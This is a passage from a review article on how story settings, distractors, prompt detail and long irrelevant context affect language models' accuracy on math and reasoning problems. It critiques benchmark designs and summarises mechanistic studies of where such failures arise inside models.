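However, the story requires the step counts to stay below the threshold, whereas the original allows 729 itself. This rules out 12,313 triples and leaves 873,422, so a model that takes "below" literally and makes no mistakes would answer 422 instead of the original's 735.

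A second published example also has problems. In the original problem, two rectangles each have a side on the same line, four of their corners lie on a circle, and the task is to find a distance along the line. In the story, the rectangles are platforms on a construction site, one "107 meters long and 16 meters wide" and the other 184 by 17. To match the original, "long" has to mean front to back on the first platform and left to right on the second. DeepSeek R1 used front to back for both and got about 60.5 meters instead of 104. Cao and colleagues present this as a typical case of a model misinterpreting a story, but I think R1's reading is at least as natural as the intended one.

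The story also removes a clue. Neither version states whether the rectangles are on the same side of the line. The distance is about 106.9 if they are and exactly 104 if they aren't. AIME answers are always whole numbers, so a solver who recognizes the competition can choose 104, but a reader of the construction site story has no reason to expect a whole number.

These examples matter for the paper's main explanation of the drop, which is that models turn the story into the wrong mathematics. GPT-5 classified the errors that three models made on stories when they had solved the original problems, and it found this "misformulation" in about 80% of the failures. But a flawed story can also cause this kind of error.

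Cao and colleagues also asked models to write out the abstract problem behind each story. GPT-5's version matched the original 81.4% of the time on average, and 90.5% for the MATH-500 stories. GPT-5 solved 82.7% of the stories it had formulated correctly, so incorrect formulation doesn't explain every failure.

Five strong open models scored between 91.9% and 92.6% on the original MATH-500 problems and between 82.7% and 83.1% on the stories. The results would look like this if about a tenth of the stories were faulty, or if a tenth were sound but unusually hard. Four of the five models belong to or derive from the Qwen family, so they may share weaknesses.

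The results for the sub-problem stories are even harder to interpret, because the instructions for writing the stories also asked for plausible but irrelevant facts, such as a drone's battery capacity. Any effect therefore combines the effects of the setting, the extra steps and the irrelevant facts.

Faulty stories are unlikely to explain the whole drop, because training on stories reduced it, and such training shouldn't help much with a story that has the wrong answer attached. Cao and colleagues trained one copy of a Qwen 3 model with 14 billion parameters on 50,000 abstract problems and another on a mixture of abstract problems and stories. On the three sets of plain stories, the first copy scored an average of 13.5 points lower than on the originals, and the second scored 8.5 points lower.

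### When the setting changes the correct answer

School problems usually already have a setting, and strong models handle a change of setting well. Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, took 20 published problems from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, and wrote 20 more with the same mathematics in different settings. OpenAI's o3 solved all 40 in each of five runs. These problems were too easy to reveal a small effect on o3, but the new settings didn't cause the kind of loss seen on AIME.

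Long story settings can still make weaker models less accurate. In an earlier study that Strohmaier and colleagues review, long descriptions of irrelevant context lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on school arithmetic from around 93% to around 80%.

The setting of a problem can change its correct answer. In one classic problem, Steve wants to get as many 1-meter planks as he can from 4 planks of 2.5 meters each. Dividing the total length gives 10, but each plank yields only two whole pieces and he can't join the leftovers, so the answer is 8. If Steve instead has 4 containers with 2.5 liters of water each, the numbers are the same, but he can fill ten 1-liter bottles because he can combine the leftover water.

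Strohmaier and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, on 287 problems and graded the replies by hand. They divided the problems into four types:

- 213 **standard** problems need only arithmetic with the given numbers.
- 27 **contextual** problems, like the planks, need knowledge of the real world.
- 20 **weird** problems have an unrealistic setting but a clear answer, such as a count of female unicorns in Scotland.
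- 27 **nonsensical** problems have no meaningful answer, such as the age of a ship's captain given the number of sheep and goats on board.

o3 got the standard problems right every time. On the contextual problems, it took the real-world situation into account in 85% of its replies, compared with 47% for GPT-3.5-turbo. It did worse on the nonsensical problems, calculating an answer in 29% of its replies.

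The paper's title overstates these results. A model that accounts for the setting in 85% of the problems where it matters is using some knowledge of the situation, even if unreliably. The prompt also described the task as a mathematical word problem, which suggests that a solution exists. Still, the results show a specific risk in adding settings to a benchmark. If the original answer is 10 and the new setting involves planks, a model can be marked wrong for giving the answer that is correct in that setting.

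### Implausible content

A setting can also leave the answer unchanged but conflict with what people normally expect. Psychologists call the influence of such expectations on logical reasoning a content effect. Suppose all students read, and some people who read write essays. It doesn't follow that some students write essays, because the essay writers might all be non-students. People often accept the argument anyway. They are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form when it concludes that some students are professors.

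Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, found the same tendency in five models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. All five judged such arguments more accurately when a valid argument had a believable conclusion or an invalid argument had an unbelievable one. On simple comparisons, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, content had no detectable effect on accuracy.

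These models are now old, but researchers still study the effect. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites work by Balappanawar and colleagues (2025) that found it in various rules of propositional logic. A 2026 competition described in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) used 960 such arguments and scored each system by this formula:

Score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

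A system whose judgments don't depend on believability has a content effect of 0, so its score equals its accuracy.

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, tested plausibility with nested sentences such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed." Each level adds another clause, as in "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed." The implausible sentences have the same structure but swap typical actions among people, animals and vehicles, so a waiter might deliver mail.

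The benchmark has 360 sentences with one to six nested clauses. Easy questions ask who did what, medium ones ask for a count or a link between two clauses, and hard ones ask about chains of events. The table gives percent accuracy on the most deeply nested sentences, with and without thinking (a chain of thought before the answer). The two DeepSeek rows are separate models, V3 and R1.

| Model | Easy, plausible | Easy, implausible | Medium, plausible | Medium, implausible | Hard, plausible | Hard, implausible |
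|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.9 | 43.0 | 55.7 | 57.4 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 94.6 | 91.9 | 84.1 | 71.0 | 58.8 | 60.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.6 | 32.7 | 46.7 | 34.1 | 7.2 | 6.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | 79.1 | 69.0 | 75.8 | 56.0 | 32.7 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 45.6 | 20.1 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 18.8 | 16.8 |
| DeepSeek R1, thinking | 89.5 | 68.8 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 51.4 | 34.3 |

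Thinking raised accuracy in every column. On easy questions, it cut Claude's gap between plausible and implausible sentences from 38 points to 3, but DeepSeek's only from 26 to 21. On medium and hard questions, the gap usually grew, perhaps partly because accuracy without thinking was sometimes too low to leave much room for a gap.

Madhusudan and colleagues emphasize a median gap of 26.8 points for Claude without thinking. This is hard to reconcile with their detailed results, in which Claude's gap averages about 8 points across all depths and question types. The gap is large mainly on easy questions about deeply nested sentences.

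Even that gap may not be due entirely to plausibility. The two sets use different nouns and verbs, and the implausible set has more multi-word verbs. One sentence contains the sequence "sprayed at trumpeted at echolocated roared", which is hard to divide into separate verbs. The researchers also corrected grading errors by hand only for the plausible sentences. Those errors affected about 1% of the answers, but they were concentrated in one of the two kinds of easy question, so correcting them could have added a few points to the gap there.

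Adding a name or country rarely makes a question as strange as these sentences. The results are more relevant to substituted details, because a program that fills slots at random could easily produce implausible combinations, such as a waiter who prescribes medicine.

### Fuller instructions

Information about the task can have a much larger effect than a story setting. The most thorough test is *Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026), which used codebooks as prompts. A codebook is the instructions that researchers give to people who sort texts into categories. The study measured how often a model's label matched the one that two human annotators both chose. It left out texts on which the annotators disagreed, so it covers the clearer cases.

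There were three tasks, all with messages from economics experiments:

- **Promises:** decide whether each of 1,494 statements is a promise or empty talk.
- **Voting game:** assign 493 messages to levels 0 to 3 of strategic thinking, based on how far the writer reasons about what others will do.
- **Coordination games:** assign 851 messages to levels 0 to 5 on a similar scale.

Çelebi and Penczynski divided each codebook into up to four components: instructions defining the categories, a description of the experiment, the theory behind the categories, and worked examples. The promise codebook has no theory component. They then built their levels of detail in four steps:

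1. Claude Opus 4.6 removed material that mattered only to human annotators, such as greetings and payment details.
2. The researchers separated the remaining text into its components.
3. Claude shortened the description and the theory to roughly half their length, then shortened the result to roughly a quarter of the original. Its instructions allowed it only to delete text, never to add or paraphrase.
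4. A program put the chosen version of each component together in a fixed order.

For the voting game, the researchers cut the theory from 735 words to 374 and then to 158, making each shorter version only by deleting text from the one before. They checked that every version kept a list of key terms, and they used a separate model to check that it stayed similar in meaning to the full text. These checks are useful but might miss the loss of a small word such as "not".

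The design was factorial, so it tested every combination of levels. The description and the theory could each be complete, shortened once, shortened twice or absent. The category instructions could be complete or reduced to one sentence. That makes 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 combinations for each strategic thinking task and 4 × 2 = 8 for promises. Unlike adding components one at a time in a single order, this design can show whether one component matters more when another is missing.

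The table shows percent agreement with the human labels. The minimal prompt has only the one-sentence instruction, and the full text has everything except the worked examples.

| Task and model | Minimal | Full text | Full text and examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promises, GPT-5.4 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 88.2 |
| Promises, GPT-5.4 nano | 60.9 | 64.3 | 72.0 |
| Promises, Qwen 3.5 397B | 70.5 | 66.2 | 86.7 |
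| Promises, Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1 | 63.3 | 78.5 |
| Voting game, GPT-5.4 | 47.4 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| Voting game, GPT-5.4 nano | 52.5 | 70.2 | 78.3 |
| Voting game, Qwen 3.5 397B | 50.1 | 83.0 | 83.6 |
| Voting game, Qwen 3.5 9B | 53.1 | 70.8 | 82.8 |
| Coordination games, GPT-5.4 | 49.6 | 81.0 | 81.7 |
| Coordination games, GPT-5.4 nano | 53.1 | 68.9 | 70.7 |
| Coordination games, Qwen 3.5 397B | 43.6 | 74.6 | 77.8 |
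| Coordination games, Qwen 3.5 9B | 38.8 | 64.4 | 68.2 |

Agreement ranges from 82% to 88% for GPT-5.4 and from 68% to 83% for the two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and Qwen 3.5 9B. The paper's summary incorrectly gives GPT-5.4's range as the range for all four models.

The full text raised agreement by 16 to 34 points on the strategic thinking tasks, but this isn't an improvement in reasoning in the usual sense. The minimal prompt doesn't define the levels from 0 to 3 that the model has to choose between, so nobody could be sure of the intended label without knowing the theory. Letting GPT-5.4 reason at length didn't solve this. With the minimal prompt, reasoning lowered its agreement by 11.5 points on the voting game and raised it by 19.7 points on the coordination games. With the full text, reasoning made almost no difference on either.

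On promises, the full text hardly helped, and agreement for the larger Qwen model fell by 4 points. Çelebi and Penczynski suggest that models already have the concept of a promise, but 21 worked examples then raised GPT-5.4's agreement by 14 points, so the models must have lacked some information. The examples may have shown what these particular annotators counted as a promise rather than empty talk, which the definitions didn't make clear.

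The prompt components could partly replace one another. On the voting game, examples alone raised GPT-5.4's agreement by 37.4 points over the minimal prompt, but adding them to the full text raised it by only 2.6. The theory and the description of the experiment helped most when the category instructions were short, and the description helped mainly when the prompt also included the theory.

More detail can help one model and hurt another on the same items. With full category instructions, the two larger models still gained slightly from more background. The smaller ones did best on the voting game when the background was short or absent.

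Once a codebook was complete, making it 50% to 275% longer had no significant effect on GPT-5.4, whether the added text was relevant explanation or irrelevant. However, the codebooks were unusually precise and the messages came from experiments with fixed rules, so this may not hold for vaguer categories or more varied texts.

### Vague and detailed prompts

In *DETAIL Matters*, Kim (2025) tested whether models reason better when a prompt is more specific. GPT-4 wrote detailed prompts for 30 tasks in five categories, then rewrote each prompt twice to make it vaguer. Without any special prompting method, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 60% on the vague prompts to 83% on the detailed ones, and o3-mini's rose from 34% to 68%.

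Across models and prompting methods, detail raised accuracy by 47 points on mathematics, 36 on logic puzzles and 29 on questions about code, but by only 8 on common sense and 2 on decisions.

Each category has only six tasks, so one task is worth almost 17 points. The result for mathematics amounts to about three tasks. Surprisingly, o3-mini, a reasoning model, did much worse than GPT-4, which suggests a problem with the tasks or the grading. Kim acknowledges that nobody checked the prompts by hand and recommends reading the differences "directionally rather than conclusively".

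The way GPT-4 made the vague prompts is a bigger problem. Its instructions were to keep the core question but "remove guidance and constraints". A model can answer a question without guidance, but it may need the constraints. If GPT-4 removed "with 12 pens each" from the question about the clerk's boxes, no model could work out the answer, and the lower score on vague prompts would look like a benefit of detail.

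Kim measured specificity by perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. Average perplexity was 45.7 for the detailed prompts and 18.9 for the vague ones, so the two levels did differ in some way. But perplexity doesn't directly measure how much detail a prompt contains. Replacing "Emma" with a rare name could raise it without adding any detail, and adding a long, helpful explanation in ordinary language could lower it.

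Finally, GPT-3.5 graded the answers for correctness, and nobody tested how reliable its grading was. This matters most for the decision tasks, where several answers may be reasonable. The large gains on mathematics and logic make it plausible that specific prompts help, but they don't show how much of the gain came from useful guidance rather than from restoring facts that the vague prompts had lost.

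## Why would a detail that leaves the answer unchanged affect the model?

At least five explanations are possible, and none fits all the evidence. The best-tested explanation for the effect of distractors is that the added fact changes which calculations the model plans to do. When the prompt contains a long irrelevant text, reasoning models check their answers less, but this probably explains only part of their drop in accuracy. It is much less clear why changing a name should matter.

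| Explanation | What it predicts | How researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorized the question | The original version is easier than any new one | Comparing accuracy on old and new versions |
| The model learned associations with particular content | Some objects or names are reliably harder than others | Comparing accuracy, and switching off parts of models |
| The distractor enters the calculation | Wrong answers use the added fact, and a sentence with nothing to calculate does little harm | Altering parts of models |
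| A crowded prompt shortens the reasoning | Any long text does harm, mainly on hard problems, and more checking repairs it | Changing the surrounding text partway through the reasoning, and forcing extra checks |
| The model reasonably believes that a stated fact matters | Ambiguous facts do harm, clearly irrelevant ones don't, and people make similar mistakes | Comparing different facts, and comparing models with people |

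The strongest evidence for an explanation comes from changing the suspected cause directly, for example by switching off one component of the model while keeping the question the same.

### Memorized questions

*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes two signs that a model has memorized a question. The model may fail on a paraphrase with the same meaning, or it may repeat the old answer after a small edit changes the meaning. For example, if the clerk's boxes hold 14 pens instead of 12 and the model still answers 75, it may have memorized the original question.

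The evidence for the first sign is weaker than early reports suggested. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) re-tested 20 open-weight models on the 100 original questions and 5,000 new versions from GSM-Symbolic. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change in accuracy, and larger numbers in the new versions explain some of those changes.

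Długosz and colleagues then kept the test questions but rewrote the solutions to the prompt's eight worked examples in four styles. For five of the eight models, the difference between old and new questions was no longer significant in any style. If those models had memorized the old questions, the difference should have remained, unless the familiar prompt format helps to trigger the memory. However, with only 100 original questions, a real difference of a few points could easily go undetected.

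Memorization also can't explain most of the harm from distractors. In GSM-NoOp, the questions without a distractor already had new names and numbers, so a model couldn't have solved them by recalling the original answer.

Models may also use memory and reasoning together. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained small models on four-digit addition and two-step questions about relationships, with some wrong answers in the training data. The models memorized the wrong answers by building on the same internal mechanism that solved new problems correctly. A model could therefore remember part of a familiar question and still calculate the rest.

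### What happens inside a small model when a name changes

*Fragile Reasoning* examined what happens inside three models when names or number formats in a problem change. It used 677 pairs of GSM8K problems, 341 with new names and 336 with amounts such as "$5" rewritten as "5 dollars". The table shows the percentage of pairs that flipped, where the model solved the original but not the edited version.

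| Model | New names | New number format | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.3 | 63.1 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.5 | 43.8 | 33.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18.2 | 39.6 | 28.8 |

These figures count only the problems that changed from right to wrong, so they can overstate the drop in accuracy. The rates for number format are also suspiciously high. If 39.6% of the pairs flipped, Qwen solved at most 60.4% of the edited problems. It would be surprising if writing out "dollars" caused that many errors, so some of the flips may come from faulty edits or unreadable answers.

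The researchers used three methods to trace the flips. A language model processes text in a series of layers (28 or 32 in these models). Each layer updates a long list of numbers, called the internal state, for every token.

The first method, the **logit lens**, turns the internal state at each layer into a prediction of the next token, skipping the remaining layers. In flipped pairs, the predictions for the two versions diverged about two layers earlier than in other pairs. This is only a correlation, and the best measure of this kind predicted flips only weakly, scoring 0.679 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

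The researchers used an intervention called **activation patching** on the first 60 flipped pairs from each model. They ran the model on both versions and copied internal states from the original run into the edited run, at the tokens that differed and one layer at a time. This restored the correct answer in 43 of the 60 pairs for Llama, 3 for Mistral and none for Qwen.

*Fragile Reasoning* concludes that the failure passes through a few layers in Llama but spreads across the whole network in the other two models. The low numbers may have a simpler explanation, which is that the two texts didn't line up, perhaps because "5 dollars" and "$5" have different numbers of tokens. If two versions have the same number of tokens, patching the changed tokens in the first layer almost recreates the original run, so the correct answer should return nearly every time, not in 0 of 60 cases.

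The third method, **ablation**, sets the output of one component to zero. Each layer has an attention component, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Zeroing the attention component in a single layer corrected 27 of Mistral's 60 flips, and zeroing a single MLP corrected 29 of Qwen's.

Each flip had 28 or 32 chances to be corrected, one for each layer. In Mistral, switching off attention corrected the flip in only about one layer per problem on average. Some answers may have been so close to changing that almost any disturbance would have changed them. Comparing these results with random disturbances would show how many.

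Adding a fixed correction to the models' internal states repaired only 12.2% of Llama's flips, 7.2% of Qwen's and 5.2% of Mistral's. The gap between Llama and Qwen is less than two standard errors, so it is weak evidence that Llama's failures are easier to repair. These interventions help locate the failures, but they don't show whether a memory, an association or something else caused them.

### Associations with particular content

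Suppose Chicago is north of Ali, and Ali turns around. Chicago is still north of Ali, and the answer would be the same if the landmark were a painting. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models everyday problems like this, each with two possible answers. People were right 71% of the time on average, and they did better when the landmark was a distant city than when it was a nearby object.

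Some differences were much larger. In one problem, a drink or dish is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. When the item was coffee, 79% of people correctly answered that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% did when it was stew.

The models tended to do badly on the same kinds of problem as people. For Gemma 4 12B, the model most similar to people, the correlation between its results and human accuracy was 0.89 across categories of problem, but 0.40 across problems that differed only in details such as coffee and stew. Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors, because people in a second group often made the same mistake when they saw a problem again.

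Studdiford and Lupyan then looked for the cause inside the models. Each layer's attention component has several units called attention heads, which bring information from some tokens to others. They replaced each head's output with the output it produced for a slightly different problem. In that problem, they had changed either the object, such as a painting to a mountain, which doesn't affect the answer, or the relationship, such as north to south, which does.

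They called heads "content-sensitive" if changing the object mattered more, and "abstraction-sensitive" if changing the relationship mattered more. Switching off the content-sensitive heads made Gemma's answers much less like people's. Switching off the same number of abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than switching off random ones. The results were similar when they combined 15 models.

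Removing the content-sensitive heads also weakened the models' preference for correct answers, so these heads seem to contribute to correct answers as well as errors. They tend to be in earlier layers, where removing a head affects all the layers after it. The random heads weren't matched by layer, so the position of the content-sensitive heads could explain part of their importance.

The strongest models made fewer of these mistakes. DeepSeek R1 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.2 87%, and their pattern of errors was less like people's. Studdiford and Lupyan couldn't examine the internal workings of these models, so they don't know whether the models rely less on content or use it better.

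Associations with real people and places can also affect how well a model uses a document. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real names in documents with fictitious ones and asked reasoning questions about them. Accuracy fell significantly for all nine models when the new names changed the correct answer. When the correct answer stayed the same, which is the relevant case for incidental detail, the effect ranged from a 6.0-point loss to a 1.5-point gain, with no consistent sign of harm.

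Associations explain the stew example better than the Emma and Amara example. People normally heat stew on a stove, so the word "stew" suggests a particular outcome, whereas a character's name is unrelated to how many pens are in a box. The counting experiments described earlier also found no consistent difference between names from different countries.

### A distractor in the calculation

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, traced how Llama 3.3 70B, a model with 80 layers, solves school arithmetic. They propose four stages, which for the clerk's pens would be as follows:

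1. **Schema abstraction** removes the clerk and the pens and keeps the structure, in which there are several equal groups and then some items are taken away. This stage ends around layer 22.
2. **Operation planning** selects the operations, a multiplication followed by a subtraction. It ends around layer 36.
3. **Operand binding** puts in the numbers to give 7 × 12 − 9, around layer 40.
4. **Computation** produces 75 by the final layer.

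The evidence for three of the stages comes from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to detect whether an internal state contains a given piece of information. Just before the answer, a probe could detect names and objects from the story with 78% accuracy in the early layers, but only 53% at layer 22, which is close to chance. The question's numbers became detectable at layer 40, and the final answer gradually became detectable after that.

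A probe for the plan would need one correct label for each problem, but many formulas can give the same answer. Qu and Gomes therefore used activation patching on pairs of problems that differed by one operation. Replacing the model's internal states for the question had almost its full effect on the answer before layer 22, but only 21% of that effect at layer 36. By then, the model had apparently extracted the information for its plan from the question. When two problems differed only in their numbers, the effect remained large until layer 39, so planning and operand binding seem to happen at different points.

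Qu and Gomes next tested distractors, writing their own in the style of GSM-NoOp with the help of Claude Opus 4.7. They compared these with neutral sentences, some of which contained the same number as the distractor. The table shows how many points accuracy fell when the models reasoned step by step.

| Model | Neutral sentence without digits | Neutral sentence with the distractor's number | Distractor |
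|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 30.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 |

Adding a sentence with no number makes almost no difference to accuracy. Adding a number lowers accuracy a little if the sentence doesn't seem to call for an operation, and most if it does. We would expect this pattern if distractors lower accuracy because the model uses them in its calculation.

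Qu and Gomes then took problems that Llama solved with a neutral sentence added but not with a distractor. They copied the internal states from the neutral run into the distractor run. Copying before layer 22 almost completely restored the model's support for the correct answer, but by layer 36 copying had only 10% of that effect. The distractor therefore seems to disrupt the model during operation planning.

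Qu and Gomes also found 297 attention heads in the planning layers whose attention to the distractor made the model either more or less likely to use it. Doubling the output of the 134 heads that made this less likely corrected 51% of the wrong answers, while doubling a similar number of random heads corrected 19%. Doubling the heads that made it more likely also corrected 33%, so the two groups don't have simple opposite roles. The test used only problems the model had got wrong, so it doesn't show how many correct answers the doubling would spoil.

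Switching off all 297 planning heads on ordinary problems that Llama had solved reduced its accuracy from 100% to 2%. Switching off 297 random heads from other layers left it at 98%. Two annotators, who didn't know which heads were off, read 60 failed solutions from each condition. They agreed that 91% of the failures were planning errors when the planning heads were off, compared with 10% when the random heads were off.

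This is good evidence that distractors affect the plan, but it doesn't show that the plan is unreasonable. A model that interprets "five of them were a bit smaller" as a reason to exclude five kiwis would also plan an extra subtraction. The experiment can't distinguish that interpretation from a careless mistake, because both would appear in the plan.

Irrelevant text can also do harm without entering a calculation. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied prompts such as "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowered the model's score for "Berlin", even though "computers" is not a plausible answer. In the attention heads they identified as responsible, the drop came mostly from the question itself contributing less, and the added text did little to push directly against the right answer.

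Kukreja and colleagues blocked about ten of these heads, roughly 1% of each model's total, from attending to the added text. This recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average across four tasks, including 58.5% on GSM-IC and 57.3% on GSM-DC. They chose the heads using simple factual questions, so different kinds of distraction seem to share part of a mechanism. The method only works if someone has already marked the irrelevant text, so it is more useful for explaining the problem than for fixing it.

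Other evidence about distractors is correlational. Lee and colleagues found that models attended much more to distractors when answering wrongly than when answering correctly. That attention could have caused the errors, or it could be a sign that the model was already going to use the distractor. In *DAGGER* (2026), distractors about the quantities of related people or things were the most harmful, with error rates from 46% to 94% depending on the type of model. The ranges for other kinds of distractor overlapped, so the difference is only suggestive.

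### Shorter reasoning in a crowded prompt

The mere presence of other text in the prompt might change how a reasoning model solves a problem. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before each problem and labelled them "old data". They chose Shakespeare because no model should try to use it. The table gives results for 400 mathematics problems at international olympiad level.

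| Model | Accuracy alone (%) | Accuracy after Shakespeare (%) | Reasoning tokens alone | Reasoning tokens after Shakespeare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 74.5 | 67.8 | 28,771 | 16,415 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 | 67.0 | 9,240 | 6,252 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 | 64.0 | 24,180 | 11,876 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.8 | 80.3 | 23,090 | 19,879 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 | 70.8 | 29,615 | 23,380 |

With text from Shakespeare added, all five models wrote less and solved fewer problems. Rodionov and colleagues ran 30 of the problems 50 times each on two of the models and found that most of the loss was on medium and hard problems. Replacing Shakespeare with mathematical proofs gave almost the same results for the two models they tested, so the subject of the added text hardly mattered.

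The missing reasoning was mostly checking. In a separate test on easier problems, Qwen 3 32B used 12% fewer tokens than usual to reach its first possible answer, and 36% fewer between that answer and finishing. To find out whether the surrounding text caused this, Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from unusually short pieces of reasoning and had the model write them again. The model finished within those 64 tokens 21% of the time when the prompt contained only the problem, and 46% of the time when it also contained 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. The earlier reasoning was identical, so the extra text must have made the model stop sooner.

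It is less certain that stopping sooner causes the wrong answers. The largest cut in reasoning, 74%, was for Gemini 3 Flash on graduate-level science questions that followed an unrelated exchange, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. Much of the reasoning on those questions may have been unnecessary.

Rodionov and colleagues tested this more directly with two interventions. In the first, they ended the shortened reasoning with an instruction to check everything again. With Shakespeare still in the prompt, this raised Gemma's accuracy from 67.0% to 68.3%. With Shakespeare removed, accuracy rose to 71.8%, close to the 72.7% Gemma scored on the problems alone. Qwen's accuracy rose from 67.8% to 68.5% with Shakespeare and to 69.3% without, still well below its original 74.5%.

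The second intervention was to train a 7-billion-parameter model on examples with irrelevant text, which brought its reasoning almost back to its normal length. Irrelevant text lowered the model's accuracy by 3.1 points before the training and by 2.3 points afterwards. Irrelevant text therefore does shorten reasoning, but much of the harm remains when the length is mostly restored. The extra text also seems to make the checks less effective.

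This explanation applies mainly to long additions. A few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened Qwen 3.5's reasoning by 18%, but a name or country adds only a few tokens. Rodionov and colleagues didn't test additions that short.

### A reasonable belief that the fact matters

People usually mention things for a reason. The philosopher Paul Grice made relevance one of his rules of cooperative conversation, which *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) gives as "Be relevant in your utterance." Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson later argued that listeners assume what someone tells them is worth the effort of processing. A reader who follows these principles will look for a use for every fact in a question.

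The main evidence comes from *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, the re-run described earlier, in which distractors did little harm once an audit removed the ambiguous ones. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) reports a similar pattern for simple statements. Both people and weaker models had particular difficulty with questions that invited a plausible inference.

The stew problem may be another example. If someone mentions that Ali turned on the stove, a reader may assume that Ali is cooking the stew, because otherwise there would be no reason to mention the stove. Coffee is more likely to come from a machine or a kettle, so mentioning the stove suggests less about coffee. On this view, associations help form reasonable beliefs, because what people know about stew determines which inference seems reasonable.

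One way to test this explanation is to tell the model that some facts may not matter. When Shi and colleagues did this, the instruction recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to the added sentences. Either a mistaken belief about relevance wasn't the main cause of the loss, or the instruction didn't change that belief much. Current models may respond differently. The other evidence comes from comparing questions with each other, or models with people, without changing what the model believes about the question.

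### From small models to large ones

Most of the internal experiments used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The findings of *Fragile Reasoning* are the least likely to carry over to larger models, because its three models were almost the same size but gave very different results.

The four stages have better support. Qu and Gomes found them in the same order in models with 9, 14 and 70 billion parameters, and in all three the damage from distractors occurred before operation planning ended. However, planning ended 45% of the way through Llama's layers and about 65% of the way through those of the other two models. The most important heads in Llama and Gemma encouraged use of the distractor, while those in Qwen discouraged it.

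Researchers outside the companies can't run these experiments on closed models such as Claude or GPT-5, because they can't access the models' internal states. They can still change the prompt, and the results for Gemini 3 Flash show that a crowded prompt shortens reasoning in at least one commercial model.

Irrelevant detail also affects the strongest models much less. Llama 3.3 70B lost 17 points to the distractors in Qu and Gomes's test, whereas a clearly irrelevant sentence lowers a strong recent model's score by a few points at most. Those few errors could have the same cause as Llama's, but they could also come from ambiguous questions or chance variation between runs.

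## How can details be ordered and added step by step?

One version of a question is more detailed than another if it states everything the other states and something more. A researcher can make a question more detailed by adding one fact at a time, and measure how accuracy changes with each addition. However, the effect of a fact can depend on which facts the question already contains, so results from a single series of additions can be misleading.

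### Ordering versions by the facts they state

Let F(A) be the set of facts that version A states. Version B is more detailed than A when F(B) contains everything in F(A) and at least one other fact:

F(A) ⊂ F(B)

"Emma, a clerk, packs 7 boxes" and "A clerk in Kenya packs 7 boxes" are both more detailed than "A clerk packs 7 boxes". But we can't rank the first two against each other, because the first gives no country and the second gives no name. "Emma, a clerk in Kenya, packs 7 boxes" is more detailed than all three.

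An order that leaves some pairs unranked is called a partial order. Two versions that differ only by a substituted detail are always unranked. For example, the Emma and Amara versions each contain a name that the other doesn't, so neither is more detailed.

Some facts follow from others. Anyone who knows where Nairobi is can infer from "a clerk in Nairobi" that the clerk is in Kenya. Writing "Nairobi, Kenya" avoids having to decide whether the model knows this.

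A writer can also easily drop a fact by accident when adding detail. "Emma packs 7 boxes" sounds more specific than "A clerk packs 7 boxes", but it leaves out that the person is a clerk, so neither version ranks as more detailed than the other.

### What other rankings miss

The table compares six versions of the question about the pens. Each one ends with "How many pens are left?", and the word counts include that sentence.

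| Version | Added facts | Words | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk packs 7 boxes with 12 pens each, then removes 9 pens. | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| A clerk packs 7 boxes, putting 12 pens into each one of the boxes, and then removes 9 pens. | 0 | 24 | 0 |
| Emma, a clerk, packs 7 boxes with 12 pens each, then removes 9 pens. | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| A clerk in Kenya packs 7 boxes with 12 pens each, then removes 9 pens. | 1 | 20 | 1 |
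| Emma, a clerk in Kenya, packs 7 boxes with 12 pens each, then removes 9 pens. | 2 | 21 | 2 |
| On a rainy day, a tired clerk packs 7 boxes with 12 pens each, then removes 9 pens. | 2 | 23 | 0 |

Ranking by length puts the wordy version first, although it adds no facts. Counting named entities, such as particular people and places, misses the rain and the clerk's tiredness. Even counting added facts gives the rainy version the same rank as the one about Emma in Kenya, although the two share no added facts.

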